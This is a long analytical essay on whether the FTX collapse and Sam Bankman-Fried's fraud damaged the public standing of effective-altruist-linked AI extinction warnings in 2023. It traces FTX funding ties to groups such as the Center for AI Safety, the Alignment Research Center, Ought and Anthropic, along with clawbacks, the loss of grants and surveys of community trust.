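# How the FTX Collapse Affected the Reception of Effective Altruist Warnings About AI in 2023

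## FTX, effective altruism and the AI extinction warnings of 2023

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. Many of them prioritize risks from artificial intelligence. In November 2022, FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange of the movement's best-known donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, went bankrupt, and about a month later he was arrested for fraud. His charitable fund had funded AI safety work. Less than seven months after the bankruptcy, organizations with ties to the movement were warning that AI could wipe out humanity.

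The FTX scandal may have made people less willing to listen to effective altruist warnings about AI, or it may mostly have given people who already disliked the warnings a new way to attack them. Both could be partly true. Telling them apart requires care about when events happened, what the movement believes, and what it would mean to harm a warning.

### How FTX failed

In 2019, two years after he co-founded the trading firm Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried opened FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that held customers' money and coins while they traded. At its height, FTX was valued at $32 billion, according to Fortune (2023). Bankman-Fried falsely told customers that FTX kept their deposits safe and separate from the company's own assets. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Samuel Bankman-Fried Sentenced to 25 Years*, he channeled billions of dollars of deposits to Alameda and spent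 the money on investments, real estate, political donations and the repayment of Alameda's loans. On his orders, colleagues altered FTX's code so that Alameda could withdraw practically without limit. Alameda took about $8 billion of this money through bank accounts it controlled, where customers sent their dollars before FTX had an account of its own.

FTX collapsed in nine days. Fortune (2024) starts its account with a balance sheet that the trade outlet CoinDesk published on 2 November 2022. It showed that about 40% of Alameda's $14.6 billion in assets consisted of FTT, a token that FTX had created. Alameda's solvency therefore depended on confidence in FTX. Binance, a rival exchange, announced that it would sell its own FTT, worth around $529 million. The token's price fell and customers withdrew some $6 billion.

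An exchange that keeps its customers' deposits can survive a run like that by returning them, but FTX could not repay its customers. Binance agreed on 8 November to buy the company and backed out the next day. On Friday 11 November, FTX, Alameda and more than a hundred affiliates filed for bankruptcy, with a shortfall of about $8 billion in FTX's accounts.

Bahamian police arrested Bankman-Fried on 12 December. At his trial in New York the following autumn, his lawyers said he was an overstretched young founder who had made mistakes in good faith. Three of his closest colleagues, Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh, had pleaded guilty and testified that he directed the fraud. The jury convicted him on all seven counts, and the judge later sentenced him to 25 years in prison. An appeals court upheld the conviction in June 2026, the same week he applied for a presidential pardon, as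 ABC News reported in *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026). In September he asked the Supreme Court to review the conviction, according to Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*.

### Earning to give, and the turn to AI

Fraudsters often give to charity without anyone blaming the charity's philosophy, but Bankman-Fried had presented his whole career as an application of effective altruism. Effective altruists advised young people to "earn to give", which meant taking a highly paid job in order to have more to donate. According to the FTX Future Fund's launch announcement (2022), he decided to do this at age 20. Kahn (2022) reported in *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* that he often told journalists he had gone into finance, and then moved into cryptocurrency, only to have more to donate.

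Sam Bankman-Fried's early career is reasonably consistent with a sincere belief in effective altruism. After a physics degree at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he worked at the trading firm Jane Street and gave away about half his salary. In late 2017 he spent two months as director of development at the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that promotes the movement, before starting Alameda. It is harder to say how much he believed in effective altruism by the end. In an interview with Vox days after the bankruptcy, he agreed that his "ethics stuff" was "mostly a front", but he later said he had meant corporate-responsibility talk rather than effective altruism.

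The movement he joined took shape in the 2000s and got its name in 2011. The philosophers who most influenced it are Peter Singer, Toby Ord and William MacAskill. Its members try to choose between causes impartially by asking how large a problem is, how much extra effort would help, and how few other people are working on it. Many who applied this method to people alive today favored malaria nets and other cheap health programs in poor countries. Others concluded that farmed animals should come first.

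A third group arrived at AI, usually through longtermism, the view that protecting people who will live in the far future is a leading moral priority. Longtermists argue roughly that people matter equally whenever they live, that the future could contain vastly more people than the present, and that extinction would prevent all of those lives, so even a small cut in its probability is worth a great deal. If humanity's survival would mean ten trillion future lives, for example, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million would save ten million lives on average, which few health charities could match. Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) put the chance that AI would cause extinction or an equally permanent disaster within a century at about one in ten, well above its figures for nuclear war or engineered pandemics. Hardly anyone was working on the problem in the 2010s, and AI looked like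 a good place to put money, judged by all three of the movement's questions.

Critics find this kind of calculation unpersuasive because the answer depends almost entirely on numbers that nobody can check. But people in 2023 could reject such calculations, along with longtermism and Bankman-Fried, and still have reason to take the warnings about AI seriously. A one percent chance of killing the eight billion people now alive is bad enough without counting their descendants. And researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who did much to invent modern AI, came to fear extinction without being effective altruists.

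The FTX Future Fund connected Bankman-Fried's money to the movement's interest in AI. It planned to give away at least $100 million in 2022 and, in principle, as much as $1 billion. By September it had committed about $160 million across all its causes. Its published list of interests began with "the safe development of artificial intelligence", though the staff said that the order did not reflect priority. MacAskill was on the team. The launch post said that most of the foundation's money came from Bankman-Fried, with major contributions from Ellison, Wang and Singh. All four were later prosecuted.

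### The two warnings

The extinction warnings of 2023 were public statements that advanced AI could end or permanently cripple humanity. Two drew most of the attention.

In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released about a week earlier. The letter's reasons included propaganda, lost jobs and the possible loss of control over civilization, and its demand was specific enough for readers to argue with.

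The Center for AI Safety released the second warning, a single sentence of 22 words, in May. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It offered no argument, probability or policy. Several hundred people signed it, including Hinton, Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement is an unusually good test case because, without an argument, it could persuade readers only through who had signed it.

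Both organizations had some connection with effective altruism. The Center for AI Safety had taken money from the movement's funders, including FTX, while the Future of Life Institute's connection was more through ideas and people. Most of the famous signatories of the May statement had no connection with the movement.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 February 2022 | The Future Fund launches |
| 2 November 2022 | CoinDesk reports on Alameda's balance sheet |
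| 10 November 2022 | The Future Fund's staff resign |
| 11 November 2022 | FTX files for bankruptcy |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 12 December 2022 | Police arrest Bankman-Fried in the Bahamas |
| 22 March 2023 | Date on the Future of Life Institute's pause letter; wide press coverage begins a week later |
| 30 May 2023 | The Center for AI Safety releases its one-sentence statement |
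| 3 October 2023 | Bankman-Fried's trial opens |
| 1–2 November 2023 | Governments meet at Bletchley Park, England, for the first AI Safety Summit |
| 2 November 2023 | The jury convicts Bankman-Fried |
| 28 March 2024 | The judge sentences him to 25 years |

The launch date comes from the fund's own tweet, which ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, reproduced. Accounts of the resignations differ by a day. Kahn put them on Friday 11 November, the day FTX filed for bankruptcy. But *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022), timestamped 8:07 that Friday morning, says the team resigned on Thursday, so the resignations must have come on 10 November, before the filing.

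The verdict coincided with the summit, and Fortune and *Statement Of U.S. Attorney Damian Williams On The Conviction Of Samuel Bankman-Fried*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, both support the date. The overlap is probably less meaningful than it looks, because the jury came back in the evening, New York time, after the delegates in England had finished. It matters more that FTX stayed in the news during the year of the warnings. Anyone who followed the news between the pause letter and the summit would have seen Bankman-Fried's name repeatedly.

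### Audiences and standing

The audiences that matter for the AI warnings of 2023 are the public, journalists and officials, who may have reacted differently. A speaker has standing with an audience when its members are willing to listen and give weight to what the speaker says. Standing is separate from being right, since an audience can trust a crank and ignore a careful scientist.

In a 1998 book, the international relations scholars Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out securitization theory. It holds that an issue becomes a matter of security when somebody declares it a threat to survival and an audience accepts both that claim and the case for unusual measures. Until the audience accepts, the declaration is only an attempt to make the issue a matter of security. On this view, an audience can reject a warning about a real danger or accept one about an imaginary danger.

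FTX could have hindered that acceptance in more than one way, and much of the argument about its influence does not separate the different ways. For example, a hypothetical small institute that warns about AI might have been expecting a grant from the Future Fund.

If the grant never arrives and the institute cancels a series of briefings for legislators, that is a funding effect, meaning a change in what advocates could do because FTX money disappeared. The legislators never meet anyone from the institute, but they think no worse of it.

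Now suppose another donor funds the briefings and they go ahead. A legislator's aide who used to read the institute's memos closely learns who its donor was going to be and leaves the next memo unread. This is an association effect, a change in an advocate's standing because an audience connected the advocate with FTX. MacAskill wrote after the collapse that some of FTX's goodwill had come from its association with his ideas, and "if that goodwill laundered fraud, I am ashamed", as Kahn reported. FTX's bad reputation could presumably harm the movement in the same way. There was a specific reason to worry about this, because critics were already accusing effective altruists of believing that the ends justify the means. MacAskill replied that the movement's own writings reject that reasoning.

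Finally, suppose a lobbyist who has fought every proposal to regulate software for ten years adds a line about Bankman-Fried to his usual speech in 2023. This is rhetorical use, which means mentioning FTX to discredit a position that the speaker already rejected on other grounds. His opinion of the institute hasn't changed. But a listener who hadn't heard about the connection may change her mind, in which case his rhetorical use has produced an association effect in her. A count of hostile articles and speeches therefore can't settle how much damage FTX did, because it measures how often people used FTX as an argument but not whether they persuaded anyone.

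### What would count as harm

The scandal harmed the reception of the warnings if an audience trusted them less than it would have without the scandal. Nobody can observe how much the audience would have trusted them in that case, and it is easy to make a different comparison by accident, usually between trust before and after the collapse.

The FTX scandal could have harmed the warnings even if more people took them seriously afterwards. Suppose 30% of some audience took AI extinction seriously in 2022 and 46% did a year later. If the figure would have reached 50% without the scandal, FTX lowered it by four percentage points. FTX could also be wrongly blamed for a fall in trust. Trust might fall because the pause letter's critics had good arguments, or because six months went by and nothing terrible happened.

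OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 days after FTX's bankruptcy, and GPT-4 followed in March. Any effect the scandal had on the standing of people who warned about AI therefore came while millions of people were trying a capable chatbot for the first time and forming their own opinions. A simple before-and-after figure for 2023 combines the effects of both events, and the chatbot very likely had the larger effect.

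Some comparisons come closer to showing how FTX affected the reception of the warnings. People who had never heard of the connection between FTX and AI safety can't have held it against anyone, so it matters a great deal how many knew. One can ask whether those who knew trusted the warnings less than similar people who didn't, and whether they treated speakers with FTX ties more coldly than speakers without them who made the same claim. For officials, there is also a record of whom they invited, which proposals they took up, and whether they gave FTX as a reason when they turned someone away. None of these comparisons is conclusive. People who follow effective altruism closely enough to know about its donors differ from everyone else in many other ways, and an official who quietly stops returning calls leaves little record of it.

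## Which AI risk organizations were tied to FTX, and how

An organization could be "linked to FTX" in four ways: it could have taken FTX's money, shared advisers or staff with the people who gave that money away, had another donor in common with the groups FTX funded, or agreed with Bankman-Fried that AI might end very badly. Treating these links as equivalent produces a very long list of organizations, most of which never had anything to do with FTX.

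### What each kind of tie can show

Financial ties are the easiest to check, and they have practical consequences because a bankrupt company's estate can try to recover money the company paid out before it failed, which is called a clawback. A grant is good evidence that somebody on FTX's side liked the work and that the recipient could afford to do more of it, but it is no evidence that the recipient knew about the fraud. It is also fairly weak evidence that the money changed the recipient's opinions, since funders tend to look for people who already agree with them.

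An organization could receive money from the FTX Future Fund without Bankman-Fried having chosen it. In a June update, the FTX Future Fund (2022) said it had given more than 100 outside "regrantors" their own budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars. Staff checked the regrantors' choices mainly for conflicts of interest and possible harm, and typically approved them within 72 hours.

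Having people in common can matter more than money, because someone with a role at both the donor and the recipient can influence a grant from either end. The clearest example is Longview Philanthropy, which makes grants to longtermist causes and received $15 million from the Future Fund. Fortune (2022) reported that Longview's website listed as advisers both MacAskill, who advised the fund, and Nick Beckstead, who ran it. People could reasonably have objected to that arrangement even if FTX had been honest, but it doesn't show what the people involved knew. In *A personal statement on FTX*, written just after the collapse, MacAskill described his Future Fund role as unpaid and said that if there had been fraud, Bankman-Fried had betrayed him.

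A shared second funder is a much weaker tie. That funder was nearly always Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety work in 2023, which got most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. A grant from Open Philanthropy suggests that an organization was on good terms with effective altruists, but it isn't evidence of a tie to FTX, because the money came from a different fortune.

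Shared beliefs are an even weaker basis for tying an organization to FTX. Anyone who thinks AI could kill everyone, or that malaria nets are a good use of charitable money, shares that belief with Bankman-Fried. This might explain why an audience lumps them together with him, but it isn't evidence that they ever dealt with him.

### The Center for AI Safety

The Center for AI Safety matters most here because it organized the May 2023 statement. FTX transferred at least $6.5 million to it between May and September 2022, according to a court motion described in Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). The Center had existed only since April 2022.

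The FTX payments equaled 98% of the Center's revenue for the year, which was $6,660,060 according to Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety*, a profile that draws on the Center's tax filing. That percentage alone is not enough to conclude that the Center was practically an FTX project.

But grants from the other big donor, Open Philanthropy, could also account for nearly all of the Center's revenue. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety* records a general grant of $5,160,000 in November 2022. Open Philanthropy also recommended $1,433,000 for a fellowship for philosophers and for a workshop and prizes, including some at that year's NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Those two grants add up to $6,593,000, or 99% of the Center's revenue. Together the two funders committed about $13.1 million, about twice the revenue in the filing, so they can't both have supplied nearly all of it.

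So some of the money must have been recorded in another year or on another organization's books. Open Philanthropy may have paid part of its grant in 2023. New charities also often receive their first gifts through an established charity that holds the money for them, and the Center was very new when FTX started paying. The Center is less likely to have recorded FTX's money as a debt it expected to repay. Its assets at the end of 2022 were $5,943,414, about $100,000 more than its revenue minus its spending, so if it began the year with nothing, it owed only about $100,000.

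FTX probably provided about half of what the Center's two main funders committed in its first year, which is a lot of money for an organization with five employees. But the figures give little support to the further claim that FTX paid for the May statement. The Center spent only $816,760 in 2022, and in April 2023, a month before the statement, it received another $4,025,729 from Open Philanthropy, according to *Center for AI Safety* by Good Ventures (Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation). Collecting signatures for a single sentence costs very little, and the Center could very likely have done it without FTX's money.

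### The subpoena

After the bankruptcy, FTX's new chief executive, John J. Ray III, began tracing where its money had gone. According to PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit* (2023), FTX's representatives spoke to the Center by telephone on 22 August 2023 and exchanged emails with it in early October. They wanted an accounting of the payments, which they said the Center refused to provide voluntarily. On 10 October, FTX formally requested further talks and got no reply.

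On 25 October, FTX asked the federal bankruptcy court in Delaware for a subpoena to obtain records of the payments and any contracts behind them. FTX wasn't yet suing for the money, but Scott Nover reported in the news roundup *Hard Numbers* that its new leadership was looking at whether it could recover the $6.5 million.

The news coverage seems to have stopped there. It isn't clear whether the judge granted the motion, or whether the Center handed over the records or returned any of the money.

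Other cases suggest what might have happened to the Center for AI Safety. In November 2023, *Effective Altruism Org Seeks To Quash FTX Subpoena* (Lever, 2023) reported that the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills, had asked the same court to throw out an FTX subpoena about its own donations. The American arm of Effective Ventures, the umbrella charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, settled and agreed to return all of the roughly $22.5 million FTX had sent it in 2022, according to a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum under *habryka's quick takes*. In November 2024, the newsletter writer Molly White counted more than thirty lawsuits that the estate had filed within a few days, several against nonprofits and political committees. The estate was clearly willing to pursue charities, so the Center for AI Safety was at real risk.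 Its total assets at the end of 2022 would not have covered a demand for $6.5 million.

The Center's other large funder, Open Philanthropy, was leaving at about the same time. In October 2023, it recommended what Good Ventures lists as an "exit grant" of $1,866,559, enough to run the Center for about a year. Open Philanthropy did not cite the FTX scandal as a reason for leaving, and a funder trying to distance itself quickly would probably not have provided another year of funding.

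### The Alignment Research Center, Ought and Anthropic

The Alignment Research Center received $1.25 million from FTX's foundation. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, founded the center to study how to make AI systems behave as people intend, and in early 2023 its staff tested GPT-4 for signs of power-seeking at OpenAI's request. After FTX collapsed, the center said in a short notice, *Funding from FTX* (2022), that the money "morally (if not legally)" belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, and that it would set the money aside until it could work out how to return it. In 2024 it added that it had paid the grant back to the estate, minus legal and administrative costs.

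The decision was unusually easy, as the Alignment Research Center acknowledged, because it hadn't spent most of the grant and other supporters were happy to fill the gap. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of exactly $1.25 million over two years that same November, according to Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Center*. This looks like a replacement for the FTX money, although Open Philanthropy didn't describe it that way. A charity that had already spent its FTX money on salaries and had no wealthy backer faced a much harder choice.

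On a regrantor's recommendation, the FTX Future Fund gave $5 million to Ought, a nonprofit that was building an AI research assistant called Elicit. The grant was a quarter of the fund's total AI giving as of June 2022. The fund reasoned that Elicit would help researchers learn to supervise the process an AI system uses to reach an answer, which might make powerful systems easier to control.

Ought built software and wasn't a prominent voice in the public warnings of 2023. It drew attention mainly because Christiano sat on its board. In Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*, the campaigning nonprofit The Citizens pointed out that Christiano was also on the British government's AI taskforce, and that Holden Karnofsky, a former head of Open Philanthropy, advised the Alignment Research Center. These facts are legitimate to report about a government adviser,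 but they are weak evidence of FTX's influence. Christiano's tie through Ought was that he sat on the board of a charity that took a grant, on a regrantor's recommendation, from a fund that Bankman-Fried financed. The Alignment Research Center's own grant was a more direct tie, and the center had already promised to return the money.

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, got far more than any of the nonprofits. FTX invested about $500 million in it in exchange for shares, 25 times as much as the Future Fund had given for AI by June 2022. After the bankruptcy, the estate could sell those shares, so it had no need to ask Anthropic for money back. It sold them in two rounds in 2024 for about $1.3 billion in total. Bankman-Fried's investment left FTX's creditors much better off.

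Anthropic's chief executive also signed the May statement, so the company's tie to FTX did connect FTX money with the extinction warnings. I doubt the connection is much evidence about whether the warning was sincere.

Anthropic sells AI and could gain from rules that burden its competitors, which gives skeptics a better reason for suspicion than FTX's stake does. FTX also soon became a minor part of the company's finances. Nover reported that by the end of October 2023, Amazon had pledged $4 billion and Google had agreed to invest $2 billion. Anthropic's political opponents were still bringing up the FTX stake years later.

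### The Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter in March 2023, was the organization easiest to link to FTX by mistake. It was concerned about extinction and owed its wealth to cryptocurrency, but that money came from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. According to the institute's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Buterin made a large, unconditional donation in 2021 that became its endowment.

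The Future of Life Institute almost certainly received no FTX grant in 2022, the only year in which the Future Fund operated. It reported total donor contributions of $21,898 for that year and supported itself with about $4.4 million in dividends and interest. There is no good evidence that it ever received FTX money, and its endowment gave it little need for any. The 2022 figures can't rule out an earlier gift from Bankman-Fried or an ordinary commercial dealing, such as trading on the exchange.

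Whether the institute counts as EA-linked is harder to settle. It says it is not affiliated with effective altruism or longtermism, but any organization would have had good reason to say so after FTX, so the denial is weak evidence by itself. Open Philanthropy had given it about $1.9 million before 2023, and its concern with human extinction overlaps heavily with that of longtermists. But the Future of Life Institute's *Finances* describes a broad set of supporters, with more than 1,500 donations since 2014 and early backing from Elon Musk. The institute can fairly be called EA-linked through past funding and ideas, but that does not imply that it was part of the movement or that FTX paid for the pause letter.

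### Hinton and Bengio

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are the hardest people to classify, because they signed a statement from an organization that had taken FTX's money but neither has any known tie to FTX. Critics did link Bengio to the second funder, Open Philanthropy. Byline Times reported that it had given a $2.4 million grant to Mila, the large AI research institute in Montreal that Bengio founded, and that his former student David Krueger had helped to obtain the grant. Nobody seems to have documented even an indirect link of this kind for Hinton.

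If a grant from Open Philanthropy to Mila makes Bengio's opinion suspect, Google's gifts to Mila should count too. Google had given Mila $10 million across three gifts, according to the same account, and was building the technology that Bengio was warning about. By that reasoning, Bengio had a stronger incentive to keep quiet than to warn about AI.

Effective altruism may have had some indirect influence on Hinton and Bengio. Its donors had spent years paying people to develop and spread arguments about AI risk, and the two scientists might never have taken those arguments seriously otherwise. But any such influence would have come from the wider movement over a long period, and the Future Fund existed for less than nine months.

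The Center controlled the wording of the statement and the choice of whom to ask. A reader who distrusted the Center because of FTX had some reason to wonder whether it had approached a representative group of experts, but no similar reason to doubt that Hinton and Bengio meant what they signed.

### When the ties became known

For an organization's standing, the date when people learned of a tie matters as much as the amount.

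| Organization | Kind of tie | Amount from FTX | When the tie became widely known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | Money; shared second funder | At least $6.5 million | 25 October 2023 |
| Alignment Research Center | Money, later returned; shared second funder | $1.25 million | Late 2022 |
| Ought | Money; a director who also ran the Alignment Research Center | $5 million | Public from June 2022, but little noticed |
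| Longview Philanthropy | Money; shared people | $15 million | November 2022 |
| Anthropic | Money, as an investment | About $500 million | By December 2022 |
| Future of Life Institute | Shared second funder; shared ideas | None known | No known FTX tie |

There was little public trace of the Center's FTX money when it released its statement in May 2023. In the summer of 2022, the Future Fund's public list included more than a hundred grants, none under the Center's name. The fund's June update listed $50,000 for prizes in a competition, hosted by the Center, to detect hidden behavior in neural networks, but hardly anyone would have guessed from this that the total was $6.5 million. The Center's tax filing for 2022 didn't reach the Internal Revenue Service until 15 November 2023, and the public versions of such filings normally omit donors' names anyway.

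By contrast, anyone who followed AI news could have known about the FTX ties of Anthropic and the Alignment Research Center. *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI*, a newsletter article from December 2022, listed the amounts for both, along with $1.5 million for Cornell University. It also reported that people at the affected groups feared clawbacks.

Hardly anyone who read the May statement when it came out could have discounted it because of the $6.5 million the Center received from FTX. Readers who connected the statement with FTX must have done so for other reasons, such as the general reputation of effective altruism or the presence of Anthropic's chief executive among the signatories. If the payments damaged the Center's standing, the damage should have appeared only after 25 October. By then the statement was almost five months old, Bankman-Fried was about to testify at his trial, and governments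 were a week away from meeting at Bletchley Park.

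## What the advocates lost: grants, donors and trust

AI safety groups felt the loss of FTX's money within days, though outsiders took up to a year to learn which groups had received it. FTX had probably supplied about a quarter of the field's charitable funding in 2022. The collapse also reduced effective altruists' trust in their own leaders, which is harder to measure. Both losses seem to have hurt AI safety less than the rest of the movement.

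### How much money disappeared

Published totals for the FTX Future Fund differ mainly because they come from different dates. In June 2022 the fund reported 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million and expected to make about $25 million more soon. Together these come to about $157 million, close to the $160 million it reported as of 1 September. Gamboa (2022), in *FTX bankruptcy puts charitable donations in doubt*, gave a figure of $190 million for the whole FTX Foundation and related nonprofits.

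All of these totals probably include money that was never paid. Kahn reported that the fund had pledged $7.5 million to Our World in Data, a research website, whose trustees looked into the offer and turned it down. When the fund's staff resigned, they warned that many promised grants would probably go unpaid. There doesn't seem to be a public total of what the fund paid out.

AI was a fairly small part of the giving. By June the fund had made 76 AI grants and investments worth $20 million, or 15% of the money, less than went to biosecurity ($30 million) or effective altruism itself ($34 million). Outside regrantors had picked 60 of the 76, and 15 came from an open call for applications. The fund's own staff had found the remaining one, a grant of roughly $4 million.

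Apart from the $5 million for Ought, the average AI grant was about $200,000. The published examples are mostly for research and training, such as $490,000 for a summer course in machine learning safety and $37,500 for one person's research. A few grants touched on policy, including $1 million to the Federation of American Scientists for three years of work on skilled immigration and AI. Hardly any of the published AI grants paid for the kind of public campaigning that made news in 2023.

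The fund kept giving after June. In *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, McAleese (2023) used the fund's public grants database to estimate that it gave AI safety about $32 million between February and August 2022. He left out later grants because many recipients had to return them, and he warned that the figure might still be too high if the fund never paid some of what it had promised. But the database didn't include the Center for AI Safety's $6.5 million, so the true figure could be nearer $40 million.

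Charitable funding for AI safety was about $119 million in 2022, according to McAleese's data. That total seems to include FTX's fund, which would have supplied a little over a quarter of it. For 2023 he estimated about $80 million from the three funders that made up most of what remained: $46 million from Open Philanthropy; $30 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gets most of its money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn; and about $4 million from the Long-Term Future Fund, which mainly supports individuals and small projects.

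Funding fell by about a third, roughly the amount FTX had contributed. The match is probably partly coincidence, because Open Philanthropy often makes grants that last several years, so its annual totals vary widely, and McAleese's count leaves out what AI companies spent on their own safety teams, which he guessed was another $32 million a year. In July 2023, he had projected a 30% fall. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* (2023) disputed the size of the projected fall, arguing that he had underestimated Open Philanthropy's spending, but agreed that the movement's major funders would probably give AI safety less than in 2022.

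The hoped-for funding was far larger than any of this. Berger (2024), in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, wrote that Open Philanthropy, which he runs, had expected the Future Fund eventually to give "tens of billions of dollars" to reduce global catastrophic risks, which include pandemics as well as AI. When FTX failed, Open Philanthropy cut its estimate of all future giving in that area by more than half.

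Those billions were a forecast based on a fortune that depended on fraud, so losing them was not the same kind of loss to AI safety as an unpaid grant. But the forecast had affected decisions. Berger wrote that FTX's huge commitments had made money seem plentiful and lowered Open Philanthropy's standards, and that this helped explain why it paid for Wytham Abbey, a grand building near Oxford that effective altruists used for conferences and critics called a castle. After the collapse, Open Philanthropy decided that the purchase no longer met its standard and asked the owner, Effective Ventures, to sell.

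The same forecast also gave Open Philanthropy a reason to spend more. Open Philanthropy generally assumes that the value of spending in a field grows with the logarithm of the total, so the value of the next dollar is inversely proportional to the total. If a field's expected funding halves, the next dollar does twice as much good. By that reasoning, the loss of FTX's money meant that each additional dollar from the remaining donors would do more good in AI safety than before.

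### Emergency grants and clawbacks

Open Philanthropy was the only donor large enough to replace much of the lost funding. It invited applications from FTX Future Fund grantees working on AI risk, biosecurity and building the longtermist community. Grantees could apply if they had never received their money, or if they had received it and wanted to set it aside for FTX's creditors.

Open Philanthropy said that it would judge applications from people affected by FTX's collapse by the same standard as its other longtermist grants, that it expected to raise that standard, and that it might turn down a sizeable fraction of the applicants. But it planned to give some weight to stability, since people had taken jobs and signed leases relying on FTX's promises. Bastian Stern of Open Philanthropy wrote that other donors giving at least six figures could either contribute to the effort or ask to see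 particular kinds of applications.

The emergency program's total is unclear because Open Philanthropy listed most of the grants to organizations separately. It does give one subtotal, $753,162 to help individual grantees change careers. That is small next to the fund's $32 million for AI, but nearly half of the fund's 262 grants were for less than $50,000. A student who had turned down a job for one of those grants could be in serious trouble without it.

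Grantees who had already received their money worried about clawbacks. American law generally allows the recovery of gifts that a company made while insolvent in the two years before it filed for bankruptcy, and all of the Future Fund's grants fell within that period. According to a Reuters story summarized by the American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI, 2023), some grantees were waiting for money they had been promised, while others were trying to repay grants before anyone could order them to.

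One reader of Open Philanthropy's call asked whether it would guarantee grantees against clawbacks, suggesting that this might cost little and would spare many people a lot of worry. A staff member replied that Open Philanthropy didn't expect to offer anything like that. Another reader explained that such a guarantee could backfire. A graduate student with no savings is hardly worth suing, because he can simply go bankrupt, but one backed by a rich foundation may be. The same reader added that some grantees would feel morally obliged to return the money whether or not a court made them.

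In the cases with a known outcome, recipients returned nearly everything. The Alignment Research Center repaid its grant, minus costs, and the American and British arms of Effective Ventures together agreed to pay the estate about $26.8 million, as much as they had received from FTX in 2022. These organizations had other donors and something to lose, so they may not be typical. The estate had much less reason to pursue someone who had received $20,000 for a summer of research. For those that repaid, FTX's grants had worked more like loans, and a charity that feared it might have to repay could not safely spend money it already had.

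### A tighter year for AI safety

Competition for the remaining money was harder in 2023. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's grant report *April 2023* (2023), the fund spent about $1 million a month that spring and had just under $1 million in reserve on 3 July. It had raised its standard so far that it would have refused 28% of the grants it made earlier in 2022. At one point the fund put on hold about 40% of the grants that still met the standard, apparently without telling at least one applicant.

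In July 2023, the researcher John Wentworth wrote that funders of AI alignment work, which aims to make AI systems do what their makers intend, used to complain about having too few good projects but now complained about having too little money. *Observations on the funding landscape*, which quotes him, also reports that Lightspeed Grants, a new program with around $5 million to give, received about 600 applications.

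FTX was only one cause of the funding shortage. Open Philanthropy, which had supplied about 45% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022, was deliberately making the two organizations less dependent on each other. Its assets had fallen by about half during 2022, largely because Meta's share price fell. It was also short of staff, and in September 2023 only one employee's main job was making grants for technical AI safety. Meanwhile, by rough estimates, the number of full-time technical AI safety researchers had grown from about 20 in late 2016 to about 300 in September 2022. A field that size would have had trouble finding enough money even if FTX had never existed.

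Some of the gap began to close within the year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $21 million across its causes in the first half of 2023, more than in all of 2022. Berger wrote that Open Philanthropy lifted a pause on new commitments to work on catastrophic risks early in 2023 and set a goal of roughly doubling its spending on that work over the next few years. It kept the higher standard it had adopted after FTX failed, partly to avoid the "rashness and profligacy" of that period.

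The loss of funding probably had little effect on the two famous warnings. The Future of Life Institute had its own endowment, and the Center for AI Safety had money from Open Philanthropy. Students, independent researchers and small new projects lost the most. The field may have lost some good research as a result, and perhaps some future advocates, but it is hard to name a public warning that didn't appear in 2023 for lack of FTX money.

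### What effective altruists thought afterwards

The movement's members had reason to be angry with their leaders as well as with Bankman-Fried. The New York Times reported that the Future Fund's second-largest grant, of $13.9 million, went to the Centre for Effective Altruism, where MacAskill chaired the British board and Beckstead the American one. Dustin Moskovitz, by then the movement's most important donor, wrote on Twitter that effective altruism had either encouraged Bankman-Fried's unethical behavior or given him a convenient excuse for it, and that "either is bad".

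Rethink Priorities' *FTX Community Response Survey Results* cover 1,312 effective altruists surveyed in December 2022. On a ten-point scale, they rated their satisfaction with the community about half a point lower on average than they remembered it being at the start of November, and the median fell from 8 to 7. About 31% had substantially lost trust in the movement's public figures or leaders, and 38% were less likely to associate themselves with effective altruism publicly.

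Only 25% of respondents said the FTX crisis had given them concerns about effective altruism's principles, while 58% had concerns about its central organizations. Respondents who cared most about longtermist causes, including AI, were less worried on every question and less likely to distance themselves from the movement. The people most likely to be working on AI risk therefore seem to have been the least shaken.

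Some effective altruists found these results reassuring, since average satisfaction was still high and most people still trusted the main organizations. Others pointed out that scales like this rarely produce averages below 7, so half a point is a big drop in practice. The second group has the better case on public association, because a movement has a real problem when more than a third of its committed members would rather not be publicly associated with it. The evidence on satisfaction is weaker. It relies partly on memory, and the *EA Survey 2022*, which compared separate groups of respondents, found a smaller difference, between 7.26 in 2020 and 6.95 among those who answered after the collapse.

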